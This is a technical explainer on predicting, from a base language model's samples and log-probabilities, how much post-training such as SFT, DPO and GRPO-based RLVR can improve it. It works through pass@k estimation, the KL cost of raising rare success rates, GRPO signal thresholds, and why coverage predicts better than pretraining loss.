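# Predicting from a base model's outputs how far post-training can change it

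## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into something people can use, such as a chat assistant, a solver of mathematics problems, or a coding agent. Anyone with access to the base model can sample text from it, and those with fuller access can also read the probabilities it assigned to that text. Forecasting post-training means using these outputs to predict how much the model will change before that training happens.

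Post-training can appear to change a model more than it does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives two models the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling rules and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models produced the correct name, and they differed in what they wrote after it.

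### A probability distribution over text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to make the texts in the corpus as probable as possible. The result is a probability distribution over every text the model could write, including both good and bad answers.

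To draw a sample, software picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model emits an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. Researchers use logarithms because the product of many probabilities quickly becomes tiny. A 200-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 has a log-probability of about −21, or a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The same model might still answer the question correctly most of the time, because many wordings count as correct. The log-probability measures only one of those wordings, but sampling can estimate their total probability.

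A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of questions are common on the web. A low score can therefore reflect a prompt that did not make clear that an answer should follow. A common remedy is to put worked examples before the question.

Outputs also depend on the sampler's temperature. At temperature T the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. Samples at low temperatures are near-copies of the most likely answer, and raising the temperature adds variety but also more garbage. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this on a version of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model.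 The best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt at a problem and 0.8 when it had a hundred. They also cut off the least likely tokens at each step, keeping only the top 95% of the probability. Such a cut-off can make an output impossible to sample even though the model gives it a small positive probability.

### What the main kinds of post-training do

Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program that checks the model's outputs teaches judgment.

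Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses written by people or other models. The loss is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but it is computed only on the response. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples by Lambert's account, and Tülu 3 used about a million. SFT raises the probability of the example responses whether or not the model would ever have sampled them, so a base model's failure to produce an answer sets no firm limit on what SFT can teach. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that post-training mainly selects how a model expresses what it learned in pretraining. It arose from the observation that small example sets can change behaviour a great deal.

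In preference optimisation, a person or an AI judge first picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict these choices, have the language model generate responses, and train it to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Lambert compares a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's answers before and after DPO to a request to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two answers contain similar information, but the later one is longer and has numbered points and headings.

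Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks correctness, for example by matching a final number or running unit tests on code. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on that model family. A correct answer earns a fixed positive reward, and anything else earns zero. During this stage, the model trains on its own samples and is not shown solutions. After training with about 30,000 prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6.

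A widely used algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at first with a learned reward model as the scorer. For each question the current model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that work. The scorer gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each one:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

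A training step makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, with limits on how much a single step can change the model.

If 2 of the 64 answers to a hard question are right, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.174. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each wrong one about −0.18, so training strongly reinforces the rare successes. Some later variants weaken this effect by not dividing by the standard deviation. If all 64 answers fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why so much of the forecasting literature concerns tail mass, the small total probability a model gives to a class of rare outputs such as correct solutions to a hard problem.

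Developers usually combine several post-training methods. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train a model with SFT, split it into specialists that each get more SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merge the specialists by training one model to learn from all of them. A forecast about post-training is therefore of little use unless the forecaster specifies the recipe.

### Pass@1, pass@k and how to estimate them

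Pass@1 is the success rate of a single sample. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples solves the problem, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if each sample succeeds with probability p. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems on which Codex had single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred samples, Codex would almost certainly solve each of the first two at least once, and its pass@100 on the third would be about 0.39.

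In practice nobody knows p. The obvious shortcut is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but on average this gives too low a figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. This estimator is unbiased: over many repetitions its average is the true value.

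For the earlier question with 2 correct answers in 64, pass@1 is 2/64, or 0.03. For pass@8, the fraction simplifies to (56 × 55)/(64 × 63) = 0.764, which gives an estimate of about 0.24. The shortcut would have given 0.22. With no correct answers, the estimator returns zero for every k. That zero can be unreliable, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.005 yields 64 straight failures about 73% of the time.

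A benchmark average doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but their pass@8 scores are 0.996 and 0.5. Under GRPO, the second model would have nothing to learn from, since each group of sampled answers would be entirely correct or entirely wrong.

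### Distance between two models

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Draw outputs from the tuned model P, take for each the logarithm of its probability under P divided by its probability under the base model Q, and average:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero for identical distributions and grows without limit as P concentrates on outputs that are very rare under Q. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ.

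If training lifts the success rate on the hard question from 1 in 32 to 0.9, the KL divergence is at least 2.8 nats, counting only whether answers are right or wrong. Any change in wording adds to it. Preference optimisation and RLVR commonly reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence, to keep the model near its starting point. Tülu 3 reports that on GSM8K, a weaker SFT checkpoint (a saved state of the model) reached the same training reward as a stronger DPO checkpoint, but had to move further in KL. The stronger checkpoint usually led to better scores on test questions.

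### What a forecast can be about

One target is the gain in reliability, meaning how much pass@1 will rise on a task the base model already solves some of the time. Part of that gain can come simply from the model learning to finish its answers, as it did for one of the two models in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), which studied mathematics problems that base models solve in fewer than about one sample in ten. For that model, problems on which more base samples lacked a final boxed answer tended to gain more from training, with a correlation of 0.26.

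Another target is the set of problems that become solvable at all. Forecasting this requires a stated sampling budget, because no finite number of failures proves that a success has probability zero. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore uses the term "effective support" for whether successes occur often enough to be found within a feasible budget. In one experiment, a small model had to chain simple operations on strings of digits. Reinforcement learning raised one checkpoint's pass@1 from 0.75 to 0.99 but its pass@64 only from 0.89 to 1.00, so most of the change was in reliability. It raised a weaker checkpoint's pass@1 from 0.06 to 0.45 and its pass@64 from 0.18 to 0.48, so many problems became solvable within 64 samples for the first time. Qu also notes that when few answers are possible, a model given a large budget will sometimes find the right one by luck.

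Post-training can also change a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could do several things, such as refuse a request or comply, or answer bluntly or warmly. Pass@k is of little use for forecasting these changes, because a base model can usually produce every alternative and the forecast is about which will dominate. Dispositions can also change when no one is trying to change them. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5 during RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following prompts. A drop that small could be partly noise, but developers would like to know about such side effects in advance.

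### What the forecaster may look at

Samples alone are the easiest evidence to collect, because they require only running the model and checking its answers. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and found that a higher pass@k beforehand generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards. It suggests using the base score as a test, which takes little compute, of whether training will help. The method fails where successes are too rare to count. According to *Before They Can Solve* (2026), base models typically score zero on agentic coding tasks, where a model must issue a long series of commands to repair real software, no matter how many samples one draws.

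Log-probabilities avoid this problem, because a researcher can feed the base model a text it did not write and read off the probability of each token. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* uses correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by a larger model of the same family, and records the average log-probability, the least likely step and several similar statistics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, use pairs of responses, one good and one with deliberate flaws, and count how often the base model gives the good one the higher probability. Both methods require a good answer to exist already. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, the larger model solved only 127 of one base model's problems and 191 of the other's, so the likelihood statistics exist only for those problems.

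Short trial training runs give the most direct evidence but require the most compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers took 36 models through the pipeline and fitted curves linking pretraining loss to later performance. Reward rose linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute. Other models that have already been post-trained can also provide evidence. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* found that they predict which problems will improve better than signals from the base model do. Both methods use evidence beyond the base model's outputs. A forecast from those outputs alone has to approach their accuracy with less compute.

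### Who wants the forecast

Developers want this forecast to help them choose a checkpoint. Pretraining and SFT produce many saved versions of a model, and the one that scores best now may not be the best one to train further. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how teams run reinforcement learning, cites work in which higher SFT scores did not reliably predict better results after reinforcement learning. A ranking is enough to make that choice. Li and colleagues define the task as finding a score that can be computed from base models alone and ranks them in the same order as their performance after training.

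Drawing 64 samples on each of a few hundred problems takes very little compute compared with post-training. According to figures Lambert quotes, the final reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute, took another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. Lambert also estimates that developing a recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs.

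A forecast has to cover more when it is used to judge a model before release. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and the developer would like to know beforehand what others could make it do. Neither a ranking nor a forecast for one recipe helps with this, because outsiders choose their own data, methods and budgets. They can also use SFT on solutions from a stronger model, which works even if the base model never samples a success. A long run of failures in the base model's samples may therefore be evidence that the developer's own planned RLVR run would stall, but it is little evidence of what someone with good examples could achieve.

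## How rare an output can be and still be reinforced

Reinforcement learning rewards only text that the model has sampled, so training has almost nothing to reinforce if the base model almost never produces a correct solution. According to the tail-mass argument, the base model's tail mass on correct solutions should therefore limit what training can achieve. A short proof establishes this limit for outputs with a probability of exactly zero, but for rare outputs the limit depends on how many samples the training run draws.

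### The optimum of KL-regularised training

Call the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, and let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. KL-regularised reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The sum runs over all responses, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Now define another distribution by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

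π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses the same relation in reverse. It computes a reward from the ratio of trained to starting probabilities, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

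This formula multiplies each response's old probability by a positive factor, so a response that started at zero stays at zero, however large its reward. True zeros are unusual, though, because a language model's last layer gives every token a positive probability. A zero normally comes from a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens.

The result is older than language models. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov studied a controller that can change a system's probability of moving to each next state, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. The best controller multiplies each uncontrolled probability by an exponential of the next state's value. In Todorov's set-up, a transition with zero probability keeps zero probability by definition. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, derived the same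 exponential form from a hard limit on the divergence. They also used the method to learn to choose among strokes in simulated robot table tennis. From an initial success rate of about 24% it could stall at about 39%, while a better starting point let it reach about 59%. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits proofs of the optimum to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023).

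*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the pretrained language model as a prior belief and the exponentiated reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for whole trajectories, so it also covers an agent that takes many actions before it receives a reward.

Real training runs only approximate this optimum. The network may be unable to represent π*, as Korbak and colleagues point out, and training may stop long before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that using an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a given distance. Some RLVR runs set β to zero, so the objective doesn't penalize moving away from the base model. The main obstacle to reinforcing a rare solution is then that the model has to sample it.

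### What it costs to raise a success rate

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base model succeeds with probability p. The optimal success rate is then

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

Training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). With p = 0.0001, the success rate after training is 0.015 if β is 0.2, 0.69 if β is 0.1, and more than 0.999 if β is 0.05. A modest change in the penalty can therefore move the ideal model from hardly ever using a rare solution to nearly always using it.

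Reaching 0.9 from 0.0001 multiplies the odds by about 90,000. The KL divergence is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.0001) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9999) = 7.96

or about 8.0 nats (11.5 bits). No model can reach a 0.9 success rate for less. The optimum achieves this minimum because it leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers as they were, and likewise those of the wrong ones. From a starting rate of 1 in 10 million the cost is 14.2 nats. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate adds only about 2.1 nats, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the rate.

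Best-of-n sampling is a useful comparison because it involves no training. Software draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Many papers gave its KL divergence from the base model as

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula's value grows without limit as n rises. The formula is nearly exact when no two outputs have the same reward and each output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include repeats.

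Samples constantly tie when the reward is only right or wrong. On the 1-in-10,000 problem, best-of-n needs about 23,000 samples to succeed 90% of the time. Its true divergence is then the same 8.0 nats, while the formula gives 9.0, and the gap is wider at smaller n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning under a KL budget of Δ nats by setting n = e^Δ. A budget of 8.0 nats then allows roughly 3,000 samples, which would include a success only about a quarter of the time. The true divergence would be less than 2 nats, so best-of-n would leave most of the budget unused. Best-of-n also has to draw new samples for every answer, whereas a trained model keeps its higher success rate.

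### Turning rarity into a training budget

A training run can reinforce only the successes it samples, and the number it samples is proportional to the success rate. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a realistic scale in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained models of 12 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, using 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt for 200 steps, or about 1.64 million samples. The table shows what this many samples would yield if every prompt had the same constant success rate.

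| Base success rate | KL cost of reaching 0.9 | Best-of-n samples needed for 0.9 | Rewarded samples in 1.64 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 nats | about 230 | about 16,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.0 nats | about 23,000 | about 164 |
| 1 in 1 million | 12.1 nats | about 2.3 million | about 1.6 |
| 1 in 10 million | 14.2 nats | about 23 million | about 0.16 |

When the expected number of rewarded samples is 0.16, the chance of seeing at least one is about 15%. From the second row to the last, the KL divergence required less than doubles, but the expected number of rewarded samples falls a thousandfold. Rewarded samples therefore become too rare to find well before the KL divergence reaches any plausible limit.

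The table is pessimistic because it is calculated with a fixed success rate. If early rewards doubled a 1-in-10,000 success rate every 20 steps, the run would produce roughly 17,000 successes instead of 164. At a starting rate of 1 in 10 million, there would probably be no success to reward, so the doubling would not start.

On the other hand, the table overstates the chances of behaviours that earn reward on only a few prompts. With 48,000 problems, the run reaches each one about twice and draws about 34 samples for it in total. If a trick solves only one problem and the model tries it once in 10,000 samples, it has about a 0.3% chance of earning any reward in the whole run. A habit that helps on every problem, such as checking the arithmetic, can earn reward on any of the 1.64 million samples. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how often the model produces the behaviour and how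 many training prompts it would earn reward on.

Developers may also remove the hardest prompts before reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, drew 16 answers to each coding problem from a partly trained model and kept only the problems with between 1 and 14 passing answers. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 1 in 600 chance of being kept.

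### How often a group carries a signal

When successes are rare, most GRPO groups contain only failures and carry no signal. Aphale and Liu work out how much signal to expect. Take a group of g answers, each correct with probability p, and let m be the fraction that turn out correct. If an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, the variance of the advantages within the group is m(1 − m). The average of m over many groups is p, and the average of m² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. The expected variance is therefore

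p − p² − p(1 − p)/g = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

For groups of eight this is 0.22 at p = 0.5, 0.017 at p = 0.02 and 0.00009 at p = 0.0001.

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages in every mixed group have a variance of one. The expected variance then equals the share of mixed groups, which is 1 − (1 − p)^g − pᵍ. At p = 0.02 and g = 8, that share is 15%, and the other 85% contribute nothing.

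Aphale and Liu define a threshold p*(g), below which more than half of all groups carry no signal. When p is small, groups in which every answer succeeds are too rare to matter, so the threshold is where (1 − p)^g equals one half:

p*(g) = 1 − 2^(−1/g)

An output has an even chance of appearing at least once in a group of samples when its probability is about 0.159 for groups of four, 0.083 for eight, 0.042 for sixteen and 0.021 for thirty-two. One paper uses this threshold to interpret an experiment in which longer SFT narrowed a model's outputs and left it worse after GRPO.

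They describe the threshold as the point where the signal structurally collapses, but the formula doesn't support a claim that strong. With groups of eight and a success rate at half the threshold, 29% of groups still contain a success, so learning would be slower but could continue. Larger groups lower the threshold, but they don't increase the number of successes in the same total number of samples. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, 1.64 million samples contain about 164 successes whether they come in groups of 16 or 32.

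The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a benchmark average in it understates the share of wasted groups. One of Aphale and Liu's checkpoints had an average pass@1 of 18.7% on a coding test before reinforcement learning. If every problem had that success rate, ten samples would include a correct one 87% of the time. The measured pass@10 was 70%, because the successes were concentrated on some of the problems.

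### Why supervised fine-tuning escapes the limit

SFT trains the model on supplied responses, so the model doesn't have to generate them itself. Korbak and colleagues describe SFT as minimising a divergence averaged over the training set, whereas KL-regularised reinforcement learning averages over the model's own samples.

Let p be the probability of a rare behaviour, and compare how strongly reinforcement learning and SFT push up its log-odds. Reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward follows the gradient of p, which is p(1 − p), while SFT follows the gradient of log p, which is 1 − p. At p = 0.0001, one SFT example pushes about 10,000 times as hard as the average reinforcement-learning sample, because nearly all of those samples miss the behaviour. Normalising rewards within groups changes the ratio but does not produce successes the model never sampled.

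SFT still needs good examples, and it can damage other abilities. Cheng and colleagues also trained their two models on 40,000 mathematics demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. One of the two is a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-32B. The other, Gemma-3-12B-IT, got worse in every domain they tested outside mathematics. In their theoretical analysis, reinforcement learning keeps the starting model's relative preferences among the rewarded strategies, while SFT reinforces only the strategies used in the demonstrations.

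Many recipes run SFT before reinforcement learning. If SFT raises a success rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the budget in the table would yield about 1,600 rewarded samples instead of probably none. For such a recipe, the relevant tail mass is the SFT checkpoint's, because the base model's success rate could make an achievable result look out of reach.

### Learning from easier prompts

The tail-mass argument is strongest when a model can improve on a prompt only by reinforcing successful outputs sampled for that prompt. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewards on easy problems also change its answers to hard ones.

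A model that gets each step right 63% of the time will complete a task of twenty similar steps about once in 10,000 attempts, if errors are independent. It will complete a five-step version about one time in ten, which is enough for GRPO to learn from. If training raised the five-step success rate to 0.9, and the model performed each step equally well in the longer task, the twenty-step success rate would rise to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The model would not need to complete the long task during training. Whether models carry skills over to longer combinations this well is an empirical question.

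Cheng and colleagues analyse a more general version of this effect. In their simplified model, a response begins with a choice of strategy, and each prompt has a fixed numerical description. Training changes the probability of strategy z on a new prompt x′ according to

π(z|x′) ∝ π₀(z|x′) · ∏ [ π(z|xᵢ) / π₀(z|xᵢ) ]^cᵢ

The product runs over the training prompts xᵢ, and cᵢ measures how much each one overlaps with the new prompt. Suppose there are only two strategies, and training raises the good one's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 on an easy prompt, which multiplies its odds by 81. On a hard prompt with an overlap of one, the good strategy would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.008. A second such training prompt would bring it to about 0.4. The change is still multiplicative, so a strategy with zero probability remains at zero.

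Transfer can also do harm. If the strategies that work on the training prompts fail on the new prompt, then by the same formula, training makes the strategy that would work there less likely.

In their experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen3-14B-Base's pass@1 on BoxNet, a task outside the training data, from 3.8% to 9.9%. Its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%, so training also helped on problems where even a thousand base samples would often have failed. Gemma's pass@1024 rose on the same task, although its pass@1 fell. Neither model was rewarded for any BoxNet samples during training, so a count of those samples would have missed these changes.

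They also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training. Of the trained model's responses, 12.7% used a strategy that did not appear in 16 samples from the base model on the same question. This is weak evidence that the strategies were new, since a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. But it shows that a small set of base samples can miss strategies the trained model will use.

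### Which probability to count

Everything so far depends on p being the total probability of all rewarded outputs, which can be vastly larger than the probability of any one wording. In the model that Cheng and colleagues analyse, the success rate is a sum over valid strategies and over the correct answers within each strategy. A forecaster who has only the log-probability of a reference solution therefore has no direct estimate of p.

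The sum also includes outputs that earn the reward for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model reaches the right final number through valid reasoning once in 100,000 samples and by a lucky guess once in 1,000. A checker that tests only the final number rewards both. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so at a total success rate of 0.9, fewer than 1% of samples would use valid reasoning. Training on many problems might favour valid reasoning, because a guess that works on one question usually fails on the next. On a single question, though, the measured success rate can greatly overstate the tail mass on the behaviour the developer wants.

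When responses are long, a model can look almost unchanged token by token after a large change in its success rate. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that sequence-level KL divergence is a sum over tokens and generally grows with the length of the text, which is partly why they propose a measure called coverage. Raising a success rate from 0.0001 to 0.9 takes 8.0 nats of KL divergence, or 0.008 nats per token if spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. Making one particular response of that length 9,000 times as probable takes an increase of less than 1% in each token's probability, for example from 0.900 to 0.908.

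A large total divergence does not necessarily mean that the model has gained any ability. A change in wording that adds 0.01 nats of divergence per token adds up to 20 nats over a 2,000-token answer. That is more than the divergence needed to raise a 1-in-10-million success rate to 0.9, even though the new wording could leave every final answer the same.

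## Why pretraining loss predicts poorly and coverage does better

Pretraining loss is an obvious candidate for making this forecast, because every pretraining run already records it. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of −log p over real text. For a fixed corpus, it equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model plus a constant that is the same for every model, so ranking checkpoints by loss on the same data also ranks them by KL divergence.

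This average can hide what post-training depends on. Suppose every prompt has one right answer, and the data always contains it. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.135 on every prompt. Model B is always right on four prompts in five, but on the fifth it gives the right answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Both models have a KL divergence of 2 nats. Model B has a much higher pass@1, 0.80 against 0.135. With 100 samples per prompt, though, model A solves nearly every prompt, while model B still solves about 80% of them. In groups of 16 samples, about 90% of model A's groups would give GRPO something to learn from, but almost none of model B's would.

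### The coverage profile

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues propose a measure that separates these two models:

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = Pr[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response drawn from a reference distribution π, and π̂ is the pretrained model. The threshold N corresponds to a number of sampling attempts. Cov_N is the share of responses from π to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that π gives them, so a lower value means better coverage. In the example, Cov_100 is 0 for model A and 0.2 for model B.

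KL divergence and Cov_N both summarize the log ratio log(π(y|x)/π̂(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. KL divergence is its mean, and Cov_N is the probability that it is at least log N. Model A's log ratio is 2 everywhere. Model B's is 0 on 80% of prompts and 10 on the other 20%, so it has the same mean but a much longer tail.

Good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well. The reference here is a distribution that does well on some task. If Cov_M is at most one half, 2M·log(1/ε) samples are enough for best-of-N to come within Cov_M + ε of the reference's average reward. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 samples. If Cov_100 were 0.05, the best of those 920 samples would score at most 0.06 below the reference on average.

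In the other direction, for any model and any N of at least 2, there is some reward on which best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a reward given only to responses that the model is at least 2N times less likely to produce than the reference is. The chance that N samples from the model include such a response is then at most half the reference's chance of producing one. This is a worst-case bound, and on a particular task a model could underweight all the reference's solutions and still succeed with other correct ones.

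### From the training data to the task

Pretraining fits a model to its corpus, and most of a corpus is not correct solutions to hard problems. Chen and colleagues use a transitivity property to relate coverage of the corpus to coverage of correct solutions. In their example, the data distribution gives a correct response 10% of the time, and the model's Cov_(N/10) against the data is ε. This means that responses at least N/10 times as likely under the data as under the model make up a fraction ε of the data. Keeping only the correct responses and rescaling gives a new reference, in which each correct response is ten times as likely as in the data. Any response at least N times as likely under the new reference as under the model is therefore at least N/10 times as likely under the data as under the model. Such responses make up at most ε of the data and so at most 10ε of the new reference,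 which means the model's Cov_N against the new reference is at most 10ε.

With ε = 0.01, that allows an error of 0.1. If only 0.1% of the data's responses were correct, the multiplier would be 1,000 and the same ε would guarantee nothing, so we can infer little from a small ε about a task whose solutions are rare in the corpus.

### Why a small loss per token guarantees so little

A low enough KL divergence does guarantee good coverage. For N of at least e (and strictly above it for a finite bound),

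Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

For a KL divergence of 20 nats and N = 1,000, the right-hand side is 20/5.9, or about 3.4. Cov_N is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. The right-hand side would drop below 1 only once N passed about 1.3 billion. A divergence of 20 nats is not unusual, since small differences per token add up over a long response. Chen and colleagues also show that some pairs of distributions come close to the bound, so no general bound based on KL alone could be much tighter.

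Actual coverage can be far better than the bound suggests. Suppose one text in 10,000 is of a rare kind, and a simple model that just counts frequencies is trained on 5,000 texts. There is a 61% chance that none of those texts is of the rare kind, in which case the model gives that kind zero probability. Its KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.0001, because the rare kind makes up that share of the data.

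Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage even when KL divergence is large. If a model gives a share s of the training texts N times too little probability, those texts add at least s·log N to its average loss, relative to the true distribution. The model can offset only a limited amount of this loss on the other texts, so the model with the lowest training loss can't give many texts far too little probability. The resulting bound doesn't explicitly depend on response length. The proof assumes that the model can represent the data distribution and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues also construct cases where coverage gets worse with length under ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

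They also trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. About 5% of the prompts followed a rule too hard to learn from the data provided. KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same. The hard prompts can add no more than about 0.05 to Cov_N, however badly the model does on them.

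### A loss that improved while coverage got worse

Another experiment with graphs shows that loss can improve while coverage worsens. Each graph had four valid paths from start to finish, and the training data used one of them. In 90% of graphs, a rule based on odd and even numbers picked the path, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but working it out was too hard for the model. Chen and colleagues first pretrained the model on a more even mixture of graphs, then trained it on the 90/10 mixture for 50,000 steps. KL divergence fell throughout, but coverage improved at first and then worsened, as the model gave up the minority rule to fit the majority rule more closely.

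The arithmetic is easy in an idealised case where the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart and splits its probability between the two paths.

| Split between majority and minority path | KL divergence | Cov_8 | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 nats | 0 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 90/10 | 0.33 nats | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.957 |

Training on the loss moves the model from the first row to the second. This helps a user who wants one answer but hurts anyone planning to sample repeatedly. In the real experiment, coverage predicted pass@N about as well as KL divergence did when N was small, and better when N was large. The proof's assumption fails here because the model can't learn to match the data. Web data also contains distinctions that large models can't learn, but a graph puzzle doesn't show how often this reduces their useful coverage.

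### Standing in for a quantity nobody can compute

Computing Cov_N requires the reference's probability for each response, which is unknown when the reference is human writing. KL divergence also depends on these probabilities, but only through a constant that cancels when two models are compared on the same data, and this cancellation doesn't happen for coverage. But the probabilities are available in distillation, where the reference is a teacher model.

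Pass@k at a large k is the usual substitute for coverage. When rewards are 0 or 1, it equals the average reward of best-of-k, the quantity that the coverage theorems bound. Measuring it requires problems with checkable answers and enough samples to find rare successes. It also doesn't depend on how an answer was reached, whereas Cov_N as defined above treats different derivations of the same answer as different responses.

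Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for choosing among checkpoints. They compare each checkpoint with every rival and measure the share of held-out texts to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose largest share against any rival is smallest. Suppose there are two checkpoints and N is 100. If A gives at least 100 times B's probability to 8% of the texts, and B gives at least 100 times A's to 1%, then A's share is 1%, B's is 8%, and A wins. On the graph task, this procedure selected a checkpoint with better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

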